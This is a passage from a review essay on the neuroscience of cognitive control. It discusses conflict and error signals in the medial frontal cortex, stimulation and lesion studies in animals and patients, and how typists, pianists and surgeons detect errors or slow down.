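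Recordings from electrodes inside the brain, which don't depend on the slow blood response, give some support to the conflict account. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* reports recordings from several frontal areas, including the cingulate, while patients did the Stroop task or simply read the words. Slower responses went with stronger fast rhythms in the Stroop task, even after allowing for the type of item, but not in reading. If the signals reflected only how long a response took, reading should have shown the same relation, though response times may vary less when people read.

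The cingulate result of Kerns and colleagues is therefore harder to interpret than it first appeared. Cingulate activity may predict an adjustment because it tracks conflict, or because it responds to long or surprising trials, which lead people to adjust for some other reason. Within medial frontal cortex, the evidence for a response to conflict itself is now stronger for the pre-supplementary motor network than for the cingulate.

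### The brain's response to an error

The error-related negativity seems to offer a clearer signal, because it appears when people have just made an error. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022) explain in *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* that it begins shortly after the wrong muscle activates but before the finger presses the key. It peaks about 100 milliseconds after the response. A smaller wave follows "partial errors", in which the wrong muscle twitches but the person still presses the correct key.

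However, researchers later found a similar, smaller wave after correct responses. It had been hard to see because larger signals from other parts of the brain overlapped with it at the scalp. If it is the same signal as the one after errors, several theories have trouble explaining it. A system that detects a mismatch between the intended and actual response should produce no signal when they match. The conflict model predicts some conflict on correct trials, but before the response rather than after it, when the wave appears.

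In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues review, people used one hand for 80% of responses and the other for 20%. When a trial required the less common hand, the wave after a correct response grew almost as large as the wave after an error. This fits Alexander and Brown's model, in which the signal reflects an unexpected outcome, whether good or bad. It also resembles the finding that people slow down after rare correct responses.

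A flanker experiment makes it less likely that the wave follows correct responses because people wrongly think they made a mistake. In one condition, people had to judge after each trial whether they had been right. The waves after correct responses and after errors were both larger than when people did not have to judge, but the difference between them stayed the same. People misjudged only about 1% of their correct responses, too few to explain the larger wave after correct responses. The wave may therefore reflect a check that follows every response and becomes stronger after an error.

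Scalp recordings can't show exactly where the wave comes from, because signals from different brain regions mix before they reach the scalp. Badre notes that the wave appears in recordings from inside the brain, in medial frontal areas, about 100 to 130 milliseconds after an error, and that single neurons there fire more during the same period. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) identifies these error neurons as the generators of the scalp wave, based on recordings from humans and macaques.

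### A general alarm or many specific ones

The question of a reserve depends partly on whether these signals are general, because a general signal could trigger deliberate control even on a task the person has never done.

Fu, Beam and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex*, recorded single neurons in patients who had thin electrodes in their brains as part of an evaluation for epilepsy surgery. According to Caltech, the 34 patients had electrodes that reached the dorsal anterior cingulate and the pre-supplementary motor area. They did a three-button Stroop task and a version of the multi-source interference task. In the second task, the correct answer to "311" is 3, but the two 1s and the position of the 3 both favor the wrong button.

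The two tasks produced three kinds of conflict, because the digit task could include misleading neighbors, a misleading position, or both. Some neurons responded to errors or conflict in only one task, others responded in both, and both groups were mixed together in the same areas. Other neurons tracked how likely conflict was, which could help people prepare for the next trial.

The same group of neurons can carry both general and specific information. Suppose there are just two neurons. After an error in the Stroop task they fire 8 and 2 times, after an error in the digit task they fire 2 and 8 times, and after a correct response in either task they fire 2 times each. Adding the two counts gives 10 after an error and 4 after a correct response, whatever the task. Subtracting one count from the other shows which task the error occurred in. Other parts of the brain could get either a general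 error signal or a specific one by combining the activity of the same neurons in different ways. Fu, Beam and colleagues analyzed a much larger group of neurons in this way and found that the patterns for errors in the two tasks were very similar. When misleading neighbors and a misleading position occurred together, the pattern was roughly the sum of the patterns for each.

Many neurons signaled conflict only after the patient had responded. Caltech presents this as evidence against the conflict-monitoring theory, which says the brain detects conflict while a decision is under way. The objection applies more to the timing than to the whole theory, because in Botvinick and colleagues' formula, conflict on one trial sets control for the next. A signal that arrives after a response would be too late to help with that response but still early enough to set control for the next trial.

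In *Cross-task specificity and within-task invariance of cognitive control processes*, Xiao, Chou and colleagues (2023) reached a different result with 16 epilepsy patients. Each patient did a Stroop task, a flanker task and a digit task in one session. The main analysis covered 694 electrode signals from many parts of the brain. In the fastest rhythms the researchers examined, 134 signals changed with conflict. Of these, 118 did so in only one task, 16 in two and none in all three.

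The signals generalized across items but hardly across tasks. A classifier trained on trials with the words "green" and "blue" could detect conflict on trials with "red". Accuracy was about 83% when training and testing used the same task, but about 55% when they used different tasks (guessing would give 50%). With looser criteria, Xiao and colleagues found that only two of 748 signals responded to conflict in all three tasks.

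The two experiments measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Xiao and colleagues recorded from large groups of neurons, and a general signal from some of them could get lost among the rest. Doctors chose the electrode positions for medical reasons, and the electrodes covered much more than the medial frontal areas that Fu, Beam and colleagues studied. Xiao and colleagues' tasks also differed in how patients answered, by speaking in two and pressing a key in the third. Xiao and colleagues analyzed only correct trials because there were too few errors, so their result applies to conflict and doesn't show whether errors produce a general signal.

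Badre concludes that monitoring signals probably contain both general and specific information, and that conflict signals generalize at an intermediate level. For example, neurons may respond to misleading items next to a target in more than one task, but not to every kind of conflict. Such a signal would still be limited in a completely new situation, which might not involve a familiar kind of conflict.

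Larger, newer studies continue the debate. *Task-Specific Neural Mechanisms of Attentional Control* analyzed scalp recordings from about 500 people aged 20 to 70 during the Simon task, the Stroop task and two others. A classifier could detect conflict within each task, and the researchers favor task-specific mechanisms over a single control network. In *Intracranial EEG Correlates of Concurrent Demands on Cognitive Stability and Flexibility*, Zhang, Burns and colleagues (2026) are using electrodes inside the brain to ask whether ignoring distractions and switching tasks depend on the same mechanisms. The question applies to the driver at the barrier, who has to both stop following her usual route and switch to a new one.

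### Why activity does not prove need

Even a reliable change in activity can be misleading. In *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*, practice lowered activity in parietal, frontal and insular regions. In three other regions, including the left angular gyrus and the left precuneus, toward the back of the brain, the new task pushed activity below its resting level, and practice brought it back closer to that level. Someone who saw only the difference between the two tasks would see an increase, and might wrongly conclude that these regions had taken over the skill.

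A region can also become more active without contributing to the task. It may be responding to anxiety or to the length of a trial, or receiving a copy of a decision made by another region. A comparison between new and practiced items can also miss a region that people need for both, if it is equally active in each case.

Measurements like these can show when a region responds, what its activity predicts, and whether it carries information about novelty, conflict or error. To find out whether people need the region, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether performance gets worse. The same experiment used each person's scans to choose sites on the prefrontal and parietal cortex, then stimulated those sites with magnetic pulses.

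## Experiments that stimulate, silence or damage control regions

In the magnetic-stimulation experiment, *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*, 19 people memorized five consonants, then saw ten letters one at a time and pressed a key to show whether each was in the memorized set. Some runs used a new set, and others used a set they had just practiced on 500 letters over about 25 minutes. A coil delivered five magnetic pulses, a tenth of a second apart, starting 50 milliseconds after each letter appeared. The pulses added noise to the signals of the neurons under the coil. A sham coil served as the comparison.

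Pulses over the left prefrontal cortex made people miss more letters from the memorized set, especially when the set was new. Pulses over the left parietal cortex also caused misses, but about equally for new and practiced sets. Pulses at either site did not affect response times or accuracy on letters outside the set. The researchers suggest that the prefrontal pulses briefly disturbed access to the memorized set. After practice, people can respond to a letter directly without comparing it with the set, so losing access matters less.

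Practice had lowered activity at both sites, but only the prefrontal site became less necessary, so reduced activity is poor evidence that a region is needed less. The parietal result is less certain, because the pulses had only a small effect there and the most active parietal spot varied widely between people. Participants could also tell the real coil from the sham one, though if their expectations had caused the misses, they would probably have slowed down or made mistakes on the other letters too.

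New and practiced sets alternated within a session, so the greater need for prefrontal cortex returned whenever a new set appeared. As with Raichle's new list of nouns, however, only the material was new, so subjects did not have to work out a new task.

### New rules for marmosets

Experiments on marmosets, which are small monkeys, have changed the rule as well as the material. The animals choose between two pictures, each combining a shape with a pattern of lines, and only one brings a reward. *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders* describes two ways of changing the rule. In an attentional shift, a marmoset that has learned to choose by shape must start choosing by the lines. In a reversal, the pictures stay the same, but the reward switches from one to the other.

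Dias, Robbins and Roberts (1997) found that the attentional shift and the reversal depend on different regions. Marmosets with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe, had trouble with the shift but not the reversal. Those with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, had trouble with the reversal but not the shift. The animals needed different regions to drop an old response than to learn it. The damage caused trouble only in novel situations, possibly because changing the rule can itself become a practiced skill. Cheyne and colleagues similarly inferred that holding back a default key press can become partly automatic.

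A later experiment, reported in *Differential contributions of the primate ventrolateral prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex*, supports this restriction for the lateral region but not for the orbitofrontal one. Marmosets practiced many reversals before surgery. Afterward, those with damage to the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex had trouble with reversals only when the pictures were new, while those with orbitofrontal damage had trouble with both old and new pictures.

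The researchers had predicted that the lateral region would matter, reasoning that an animal that has been through many reversals is likely to form a general strategy, such as trying the other picture as soon as the usual one stops being rewarded. In less experienced marmosets, damage to the same region had not impaired reversals. So the region seems necessary for applying a learned strategy to unfamiliar material, much as the driver applies her knowledge of the town to a route she has never taken. But poor performance with new pictures doesn't show whether the animals failed to notice the change or noticed it and couldn't apply the strategy.

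### A cue that makes a habitual movement wrong

To study the moment of the switch itself, Isoda and Hikosaka (2007), in *Switching from automatic to controlled action by monkey medial frontal cortex*, recorded from single neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area while monkeys overrode a habitual eye movement. Hikosaka and Isoda (2008), in *Brain mechanisms for switching from automatic to controlled eye movements*, describe the task step by step:

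1. The monkey looks at a point in the center of a screen.
2. After a second, a pink spot and a yellow spot appear to the left and right, in random positions.
3. Shortly afterward, the central point turns pink or yellow, and the monkey has to look at the spot of the same color.

The central point stays the same color for one to ten trials in a row. If it has been yellow for the last six trials, the monkey tends to prepare a movement toward the yellow spot before the cue arrives. If the cue is pink instead, that movement is wrong.

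On these switch trials the monkeys were slower and made more errors. Most errors were fast, because early movements followed the old color. Only movements that began at least 213 milliseconds after the cue were correct more often than chance. A neuron that helps with the switch therefore has to respond before then.

Many neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area were active on switch trials but not when the color repeated. Of these, 26 responded only when the switch was toward the side opposite the neuron, 15 only when it was toward the same side, and 9 in either direction. Their combined activity on switch trials began to differ from that on other trials 155 milliseconds after the cue, 58 milliseconds before the monkeys' choices became reliable. Hikosaka and Isoda's later review, *Switching from automatic to controlled behavior*, adds that the neurons also fired when the monkey failed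 to switch, but only after its eyes had moved to the wrong spot. The failures therefore seem to occur when the habitual response is ready before the controlled one, as in Hardwick and colleagues' model of people pressing an old key.

The researchers then passed an electric current through the area on half of the switch trials. The monkeys got considerably more of the trials with current right, whichever direction they had to look. They made fewer fast, wrong movements and more of the slower, correct ones.

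A second task helped to show what the neurons do. A single spot appeared, and the monkey had to look at it if its color matched the cue and keep still otherwise. Some switch neurons were active when the monkey held back a movement, some when it made one, and some in both cases. Those associated with holding back tended to fire earlier. Hikosaka and Isoda conclude that the area first suppresses the habitual movement and then strengthens the alternative, which makes sense because the habitual movement is ready first.

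The suppression may work through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that can inhibit movement. In Isoda and Hikosaka (2008), *Participation of the subthalamic nucleus in switching*, 43 of 145 neurons recorded there changed their activity when monkeys switched successfully. The change came about 16 milliseconds later than in neurons of the pre-supplementary motor area, as expected if the signal travels from that area to the subthalamic nucleus. Most of the 43 neurons seemed to suppress the habitual movement.

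The electrical stimulation is better evidence than the recordings, because it shows that activity in the pre-supplementary motor area can cause a successful switch. But it may have worked only by delaying the eyes, since any brief delay would have stopped the premature movements and given the monkey time to use the cue. The direction-selective neurons suggest a more specific role, but a current excites neurons of every type near the electrode. Improving a switch with stimulation also doesn't prove that monkeys need the area to switch.

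The task also made switching easier than it is for the driver. The habit had built up over ten trials at most, and each switch came with a cue the monkeys had learned well. The neurons might not help an animal facing a barrier it has never seen.

### Do people need the same areas?

Evidence on the pre-supplementary motor area in people is mixed. Hikosaka and Isoda cite a 2002 experiment in which magnetic pulses over the area disrupted performance when people had to switch tasks but not when the task stayed the same. In *Dissociating the Role of the pre-SMA in Response Inhibition and Switching*, pulses over the area did not affect people's ability to stop one movement and produce another, though the researchers acknowledge that the pulses may have come at the wrong time. The researchers also cite two stimulation studies that count against the area having a role in resolving conflict.

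Two patients with damage to this area, one studied by Nachev and colleagues and the other by Roberts and Husain, had trouble changing actions. Roberts and Husain's patient nevertheless did well on the flanker task. The area therefore seems more likely to be necessary for replacing one action with another than for handling conflict in general. But this conclusion rests on only two patients, and damage seldom follows the borders of a region.

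Some of the evidence on the subthalamic nucleus comes from people with Parkinson's disease, who often have electrodes there to relieve their symptoms. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes two proposals about what the structure does. In Michael Frank's model, it raises the threshold for responding when options conflict, which gives the person more time to decide. In the other, it switches between automatic and controlled processing after a signal from prefrontal cortex. Hikosaka and Isoda cite an experiment in which stimulation improved patients' movements but interfered with their normal tendency to slow down over a difficult choice. This result fits Frank's model well and shows that the structure affects when people pause as well as how they move.

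London, Fazl and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct population code for movement kinematics and changes of ongoing movements*, tested the idea of a brake more directly. They recorded from the subthalamic nucleus while patients with Parkinson's disease changed the direction of a reach already under way. Activity in the nucleus fell, although it should have risen if the nucleus suppresses the old movement. The monkeys had replaced a movement they had not yet begun, so the two kinds of switch may work differently. The disease may also alter the response.

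Electrode position could matter as well. *A selective role for ventromedial subthalamic nucleus in inhibitory control* reports that monkeys' neurons for stopping and switching lie strictly within the lower inner part of the nucleus, so recordings from elsewhere in it could easily miss them.

### Silencing a habit in rats

In the monkey task, the habit was only a few trials old. Experiments on rats have used much longer training and the devaluation test. When a reward loses value in this test, rats perform a goal-directed action less often but continue a habit as before.

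In a 2003 experiment, researchers damaged either the prelimbic area or the infralimbic area just below it, on the inner surface of rats' frontal lobes, before training. Each rat then learned to press one lever in one chamber, where it earned about 500 rewards, and a different lever in another chamber, where it earned 50. One lever produced food pellets and the other a sugar solution. Before the test, the rats had free access to one of the rewards for an hour, enough to make them tired of it. Pressing the levers during the test earned no rewards.

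| Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (10 rats) | Goal-directed | Habit |
| Prelimbic damage (10 rats) | Habit | Habit |
| Infralimbic damage (7 rats) | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

All three groups had learned to press at the same rate, and all made fewer visits to the food tray after eating their fill of the reward delivered there. The rats with prelimbic damage therefore knew in some sense that the reward was less attractive, but kept pressing the lever for it. This partly answers Balleine and Dezfouli's worry that an animal may fail the test out of confusion.

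The last row of the table has two possible explanations. Habit may normally suppress goal-directed control through the infralimbic area, or the rats may never have formed a habit because the damage came before training. To tell these apart, researchers have to let the habit form before switching the area off. Coutureau and Killcross (2003) did this with a temporary inactivation in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, and the rats' pressing again depended on the value of the food.

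Rats can't learn which food a lever brings from having a brain region silenced, and pressing brought no food during the test, so they must have kept that knowledge through the training that seemed to erase it. This is stronger evidence that the capacity survives than Bouton's experiments with surprising food provide, because those rats had a new experience that might have changed what they knew. It also counts against Perez and Dickinson's erasure model.

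### When silencing creates a habit

In *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, Broomer, at the University of Vermont, trained rats so that the same response was goal-directed in one place and a habit in another, as Steinfeld had. Silencing the infralimbic area then turned the goal-directed action into a habit, which could not happen if the area only suppressed goal-directed control. Silencing the area made no difference in other rats, which had only brief training in a single place.

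Broomer tested the same rats on fear learning to check that the drug had worked in the second group. The rats learned to fear a place where they received shocks, then spent sessions there without shocks until the fear faded. Silencing the infralimbic area interfered with this later learning in both groups, so the drug was working.

Broomer suggests that the rat needs the area to switch between two conflicting things it has learned. A rat with little training has learned only one way of responding to the lever, so it has nothing to switch between. This could explain both results, since silencing the area would remove whichever form of control depended on it at the time and let the other take over. The fear result is similar, because a rat whose fear has faded has learned first that a place is dangerous and then that it is safe.

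Similarly, *Inactivation of prelimbic and infralimbic cortex* (2018) links the prelimbic area to goal-directed actions after minimal training and the infralimbic area to goal-directed actions after extensive training. An area's role therefore seems to depend on the animal's history with the response. The older view, in which the prelimbic area controls actions and the infralimbic area controls habits, is too simple.

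On either account, both forms of control still exist after long training, and silencing one small area can activate the form that was not in use. The results provide less evidence about what normally triggers the change, because the experimenters caused it with a drug. It is also unclear which part of the human brain corresponds to the infralimbic area.

In marmosets, goal-directed control seems to depend on the anterior cingulate cortex. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Marmoset Study Identifies Brain Region Linking Actions to Their Outcomes*, the animals responded habitually to a colored cross when researchers switched this region off. Switching off several neighboring prefrontal regions did not have this effect. The anterior cingulate cortex may therefore do more than signal that something is wrong, since animals may also need it to use what they know about the results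 of their actions.

### The anterior cingulate after a bad result

Hikosaka and Isoda propose that the pre-supplementary motor area handles switches that follow a cue, while the anterior cingulate handles switches that follow a disappointing result. Their main evidence for the anterior cingulate's role is a 1998 experiment by Keisetsu Shima and Jun Tanji, in which monkeys could push or turn a handle. One movement earned a full reward for a while, and then the reward began to shrink by 30% on each correct trial. The monkeys got no cue telling them when to switch, but switching to the other movement restored the full reward.

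Cingulate neurons became active after a monkey received a smaller reward and before it switched to a different movement. They stayed inactive when the reward was full, or when it was smaller but the monkey repeated the same movement. When the researchers silenced the region with a chemical, the monkeys became worse at switching. Of these experiments, this is probably the best evidence for a signal that prompts a change of behavior and that the animal needs.

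Permanent damage has had a different effect. Hikosaka and Isoda cite two later studies in which monkeys with cingulate or other frontal lesions could still switch after a bad result, although cingulate lesions caused wider problems in using past results to decide. They suggest that an intact animal relies on the cingulate, but that other regions take over after it is gone. A chemical that works for a few hours leaves no time for this, while an animal recovering from surgery may have weeks. If they are right, normal performance long after an injury is weak evidence of what the region did before.

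### Conflict after cingulate damage in people

Like the recovered monkeys, human patients have usually had time to recover before they are tested. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested four people with damage to the dorsal anterior cingulate. Andy's Brain Blog (2012) reports that conflicting items in the Stroop task slowed the patients no more than they slowed healthy people. This result does not fit easily with the conflict-monitoring model, which predicts that people without a monitor should adjust their control badly.

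Other studies have found a deficit. Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues reported in 2007 that patients with damage farther forward in the cingulate adjusted less after conflict. In 2012 Sameer Sheth and colleagues studied six patients who had a cingulotomy, an operation that removes a small part of the dorsal anterior cingulate to treat severe psychiatric illness. After the operation, the patients no longer adjusted to conflict on the previous trial.

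The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Someone could lose conflict adaptation and still show normal interference, because ignoring the word "red" and trying harder on the next trial are different operations. That can't fully explain the disagreement, since Fellows and Farah also found that their patients slowed down normally after errors and adjusted when the amount of conflict in a task changed.

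Sample size is a more serious problem. Suppose conflict adaptation averages 25 milliseconds in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 30 between individual measurements. With four patients, the 95% confidence interval for their average would extend nearly 50 milliseconds in each direction, so a group that had lost the effect completely and a normal group could be mistaken for each other. With six patients, it would still extend about 31 milliseconds each way. Sheth and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each person's results before and after surgery, which removes stable differences between individuals.

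The size and position of the damage matter too. Most injuries affect the cingulate on only one side, and the other side may be enough to maintain performance. Jahn, in a blog post, argues against this explanation for Fellows and Farah's result because one of their patients had extensive damage on both sides and performed like the rest. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one person. Larger injuries usually include neighboring areas, which makes it harder to attribute a deficit to the cingulate. Even a small surgical cut may sever fibers that pass through the cingulate between other regions.

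Similar studies have been just as small or had other aims. *Cognitive functioning after medial frontal lobe damage including the anterior cingulate cortex* (Baird, Dewar and colleagues, 2006) described two patients. Ochsner and colleagues (2001) found deficits in visual cognition and attention after a cingulotomy on both sides, which suggests that the cingulate has a broader role than detecting conflict. In *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error prediction in humans*, Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) called it remarkable that it had been so hard to show that the cingulate is necessary for conflict monitoring or control, given how much other evidence implicated it. They argued for a narrower role in predicting errors quickly.

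Sheth and colleagues' result suggests that the dorsal anterior cingulate contributes to adjustment after conflict, but it is much less clear that people need it to adjust. The review *Conflict-induced behavioural adjustment* gives the pivotal role to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. In the conflict-monitoring model, this region carries out the adjustment after the cingulate has detected the conflict.

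### Errors after a stroke

In *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks*, Visalli, Maldonado and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample of 110 patients. They tested each patient between one and 14 days after a first stroke, when other regions had had less time to compensate.

The patients did two tasks designed to produce many errors. In the first, they had five minutes to draw as many different patterns as possible by joining dots, following rules that allowed only 54 patterns. In the second, they filled in the missing letter in short words, such as "s_t". A moving window hid their earlier answers, and nobody told them when they had made a mistake. Visalli and colleagues then looked for brain areas where damage was associated with more errors.

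The researchers were testing three ideas about how the brain monitors for errors. If there is a single general monitor, the same damage should increase errors in both the verbal and spatial tasks. If each half of the brain monitors its own specialty, damage on the left should mainly cause verbal errors and damage on the right spatial ones. If the half that is less busy with a demanding task does the checking, damage on the left should cause spatial errors and damage on the right verbal ones.

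The results supported a mixture of the first and third. Damage to the right inferior frontal cortex, low on the side of the frontal lobe, was associated with errors in both tasks. Damage to fibers in the left frontal lobe was associated with spatial errors, and in the right frontal lobe with verbal errors. After Visalli and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences such as age, this reversed pattern remained, but damage to the right inferior frontal cortex was no longer significantly associated with spatial errors. The evidence is therefore weaker for a general monitor than for the reversed pattern.

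The correlations between the location of the damage and the error rates were 0.36 for the spatial task and 0.31 for the verbal one, so location accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between patients. Error rates are also an indirect measure of monitoring. A patient may draw the same pattern twice because she didn't check it, or because she checked but couldn't remember the first one. The study doesn't show whether patients noticed their mistakes or were more careful afterward. It also can't settle the argument about the cingulate. This kind of map can identify only regions where enough patients have damage, and strokes damage the cingulate much less often than they damage the side of the frontal lobe.

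## Studies of experts performing their own skills

Habits formed in the laboratory are usually a few hours or days old. Skilled typists, pianists, surgeons and airline pilots have practiced for years, so studying them is a better way to test whether deliberate control survives long practice and returns when needed. They are also harder to study, because they make few mistakes and researchers can't assign people to become surgeons or pilots.

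Typing avoids some of these problems. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford (2014), in *Performance breakdown effects dissociate from error detection effects in typing*, point out that over several years ordinary people spend almost as many hours typing as expert musicians spend at their instruments. Each word also has only one correct way to be typed, so nobody has to judge what counts as an error.

### Typing errors that the screen hides

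Science News' *The fingers don't lie* describes an experiment that Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published in 2010. They recruited people who typed more than 40 words a minute using all their fingers, and had them copy a paragraph. The typists were more than 90% accurate. On screen, the word processor secretly added common errors to about 6% of the words, for example by changing "sweat" to "swaet", and corrected about 45% of the typists' real errors.

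Logan and Crump then compared what typists believed about their performance with how quickly they pressed the next key. The table shows the usual pattern.

| Typed | Shown on the screen | Typist's own judgment | Next keystroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | Correct | Correct | Normal speed |
| Wrongly | Wrong | Error | Slower |
| Wrongly | Correct, because the program fixed it | Correct | Slower |
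| Correctly | Wrong, because the program added an error | Error | Normal speed |

Typists judged their accuracy by what appeared on the screen, so they took credit for the program's corrections and accepted blame for the errors it inserted. Yet they slowed down only after errors they had really typed, even when they thought the word was right.

Logan and Crump explain this with two loops of control. The outer loop turns the text into words and passes them one at a time to the inner loop, which turns each word into letters and keystrokes. The outer loop checks the result using what appears on the screen, while the inner loop relies on feedback from the fingers. If a typist hits "r" instead of "e" in "sweat" and the program fixes it, only the inner loop receives evidence of the mistake.

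On this account, skilled performers can detect and respond to some errors without deliberate control. Post-error slowing is therefore even weaker evidence that control has returned than the laboratory experiments suggested. Slowing may not always involve detecting the error either, because a finger that has just hit the wrong key is out of position, and that alone could delay the next keystroke.

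The relation between the loops is also uncertain. Jonathan Cohen, one of the researchers behind the conflict-monitoring model, told Science News it was not yet clear whether the two loops work side by side or one controls the other. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford cite a later experiment in which researchers changed whether typists interpreted an unexpected feeling in their fingers as an error, without changing the feeling. This suggests the outer loop can override the inner one, at least in what the typist consciously believes.

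If slowing after an error were a return to careful typing, people should make fewer errors for a while afterward. Crump and Logan (2013) looked for this in data from 800 typists and found no evidence that they adopted a lasting strategy to prevent further errors. The pause may have more to do with correcting the mistake than with preventing another. That makes sense for typing, where most errors are easy to fix with the backspace key. The result may not extend to skills such as surgery, where errors can cause serious harm and be hard to undo.

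The two-loop account also raises the question of what knowledge deliberate control can use. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one letter to another on a standard keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or who typed the two letters first. The typists could find the keys with their fingers much better than they could say where the keys were. A skilled typist can still decide what to write, stop, or look down at the keyboard, but she can't easily choose individual keys deliberately, because much of the knowledge this requires is available to her only through typing.

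### Wrong notes before they sound

Piano errors let researchers study shorter intervals. In simple laboratory tasks, the error-related negativity appears just after a mistaken response. In *Nobody Is Perfect*, Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009) looked for a similar signal before the mistake was complete. They recorded scalp activity from ten conservatory students in Leipzig with an average of 15.5 years of formal training. The blindfolded pianists played scales and scale-like patterns from memory with both hands. Wrong notes in the scales were too rare to analyze, so the results come from the patterns.

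Pianists' brain activity differed between wrong and correct notes about 100 milliseconds before the key was fully down, before they could hear the note. Wrong notes came 407 milliseconds after the previous note on average, compared with 367 for correct ones. Pianists also pressed wrong keys more softly, at 59 on a scale from 0 to 127, compared with 64 for correct ones. When one hand was about to play a wrong note, the other hand played its correct note at the normal strength but with the same delay.

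Maidhof and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts the result of each movement from the command it sends to the muscles, and compares the prediction with the intended note. If the two don't match, there may still be time to weaken the keystroke, though not to stop it. Maidhof (2013), in *Error monitoring in musicians*, reviews several experiments with similar results. In one, pianists who couldn't hear the piano still played wrong notes more slowly and softly, so they can't have been relying on sound.

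Another experiment in that review linked the signal to regions involved in control. Rhythms over the medial and lateral frontal cortex became more synchronized about 100 milliseconds before an error. Stronger synchronization went with a softer wrong note and a smaller delay before it. This fits the conflict-monitoring model but doesn't show that the pianists deliberated. Some of them were playing about eight notes a second, too fast to consider each one. Regions that support deliberate control may also take part in corrections too quick to be deliberate.

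The brain signal may simply reflect timing rather than errors. Wrong notes follow a longer gap, so activity left over from the previous note overlaps with them differently. Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi (2013), in *Predictive error detection in pianists*, tested this by selecting correct notes that followed a gap of the same length, to within 5 milliseconds. A similar difference appeared before wrong notes, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058, against 0.05). With ten pianists in the analysis, this result neither confirms the effect nor rules out that tempo explains part of it.

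In the same experiment, correct notes played just before an error were preceded by much the same negative wave as the errors themselves. If the wave signals that the next keystroke will be wrong, it should not appear before a correct one. It could be an early warning of the coming error or a sign that the performance was already deteriorating.

Kalfaoğlu and Stafford had raised this second possibility for typing. They asked 19 people to type 100 sentences without seeing their hands or what they typed. Typing speed became more variable before errors, and people slowed down on the error and on the keystroke after it. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford interpret the early variability as a sign that fluent performance was breaking down, and the later slowing as a result of detecting the error. On this view, some changes before a mistake help cause it rather than being a response to it.

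The softness of wrong notes is harder to explain as a general breakdown, since it affected only the hand that was making the mistake. But a wrong movement might also be weak because the brain never fully activated it, whether or not the brain had detected the error. There is fairly good evidence that pianists respond to errors very quickly, but weaker evidence that they detect them before touching the key.

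Pianists respond to errors differently depending on what the music requires. Paas, Novembre and colleagues (2021), in *Not all errors are alike*, had pairs of skilled pianists play memorized pieces together from separate booths, with instructions to stay synchronized and keep going if either made a mistake. Isolated errors made up only 0.29% of keystrokes. When pianists played a wrong note in place of the right one, they left it uncorrected and slowed down afterward. When they inserted an extra note, they quickly played the correct one and sped up. A fixed rule of slowing down after errors can't explain both responses. An extra note uses up time that the pianist has to recover to stay with her partner, so slowing down would put her further behind.

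### When surgeons slow down

Typists and pianists make corrections in a fraction of a second, but surgeons often have longer to decide what to do. In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied how surgeons move from routine work to a more effortful state. They interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties for an hour each, and watched five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The observations covered 29 operations and 147 hours.

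In a companion paper based on the interviews, *'Slowing Down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), surgeons described two kinds of prompt to slow down. Some were planned. A surgeon removing a thyroid gland knows beforehand that tying off the vessels at its upper end will need care, and a scan may show that a patient has unusual anatomy. Others were unexpected, such as finding that a tumor had stuck to surrounding tissue. The two kinds correspond closely to proactive and reactive control.

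Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) describes the forms this shift took. In the most extreme form, surgeons stopped operating, perhaps to check the patient's scans, ask a colleague for help, or make sure everyone was ready for the next step. In a milder form, they removed distractions, for example by asking for quiet. Others let the conversation in the room continue but dropped out of it, or briefly stopped teaching a trainee. In the mildest form, "fine-tuning", the surgeon dealt with a small problem while continuing the procedure. Except when surgeons stopped, their hands did not necessarily move more slowly, so "slowing down" mainly describes a change in attention.

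Sometimes the shift did not happen. Moulton and colleagues call this "drifting", and report that it led to surgical errors or near misses. Leung and Moulton (2010), in *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases*, interviewed surgeons about why drifting happens. In their preliminary analysis, they mention time pressure, distractions and fatigue, which leave less attention available, as well as ego and overconfidence, which may lead a surgeon to look for reasons to dismiss an unexpected finding. In the latter case, the surgeon notices the warning and thinks about it, but carries on as before.

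These studies give the most detailed picture of control returning in real work, but they can't show how often it returns or how much it helps. People who describe an operation afterward tend to remember the problems they acted on. They can report drifting only if they later found out about it, usually because something went wrong, so drifting through a dangerous step without harm usually goes unreported. Patient Safety Solutions also notes that the researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgment. Less respected surgeons might slow down less often, or just as often but at the wrong moments.

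Even experts don't agree on when to slow down. In *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments* (2014), expert surgeons watched videos of operations and thought aloud as if they were in the operating room. They identified many moments for slowing down, but often chose different ones. Perhaps several of them would have been equally safe while paying attention at different points. But unless the patient came to harm, the disagreement makes it hard to say that a surgeon should have slowed down in a particular case and didn't.

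### Practiced emergencies that arrive without warning

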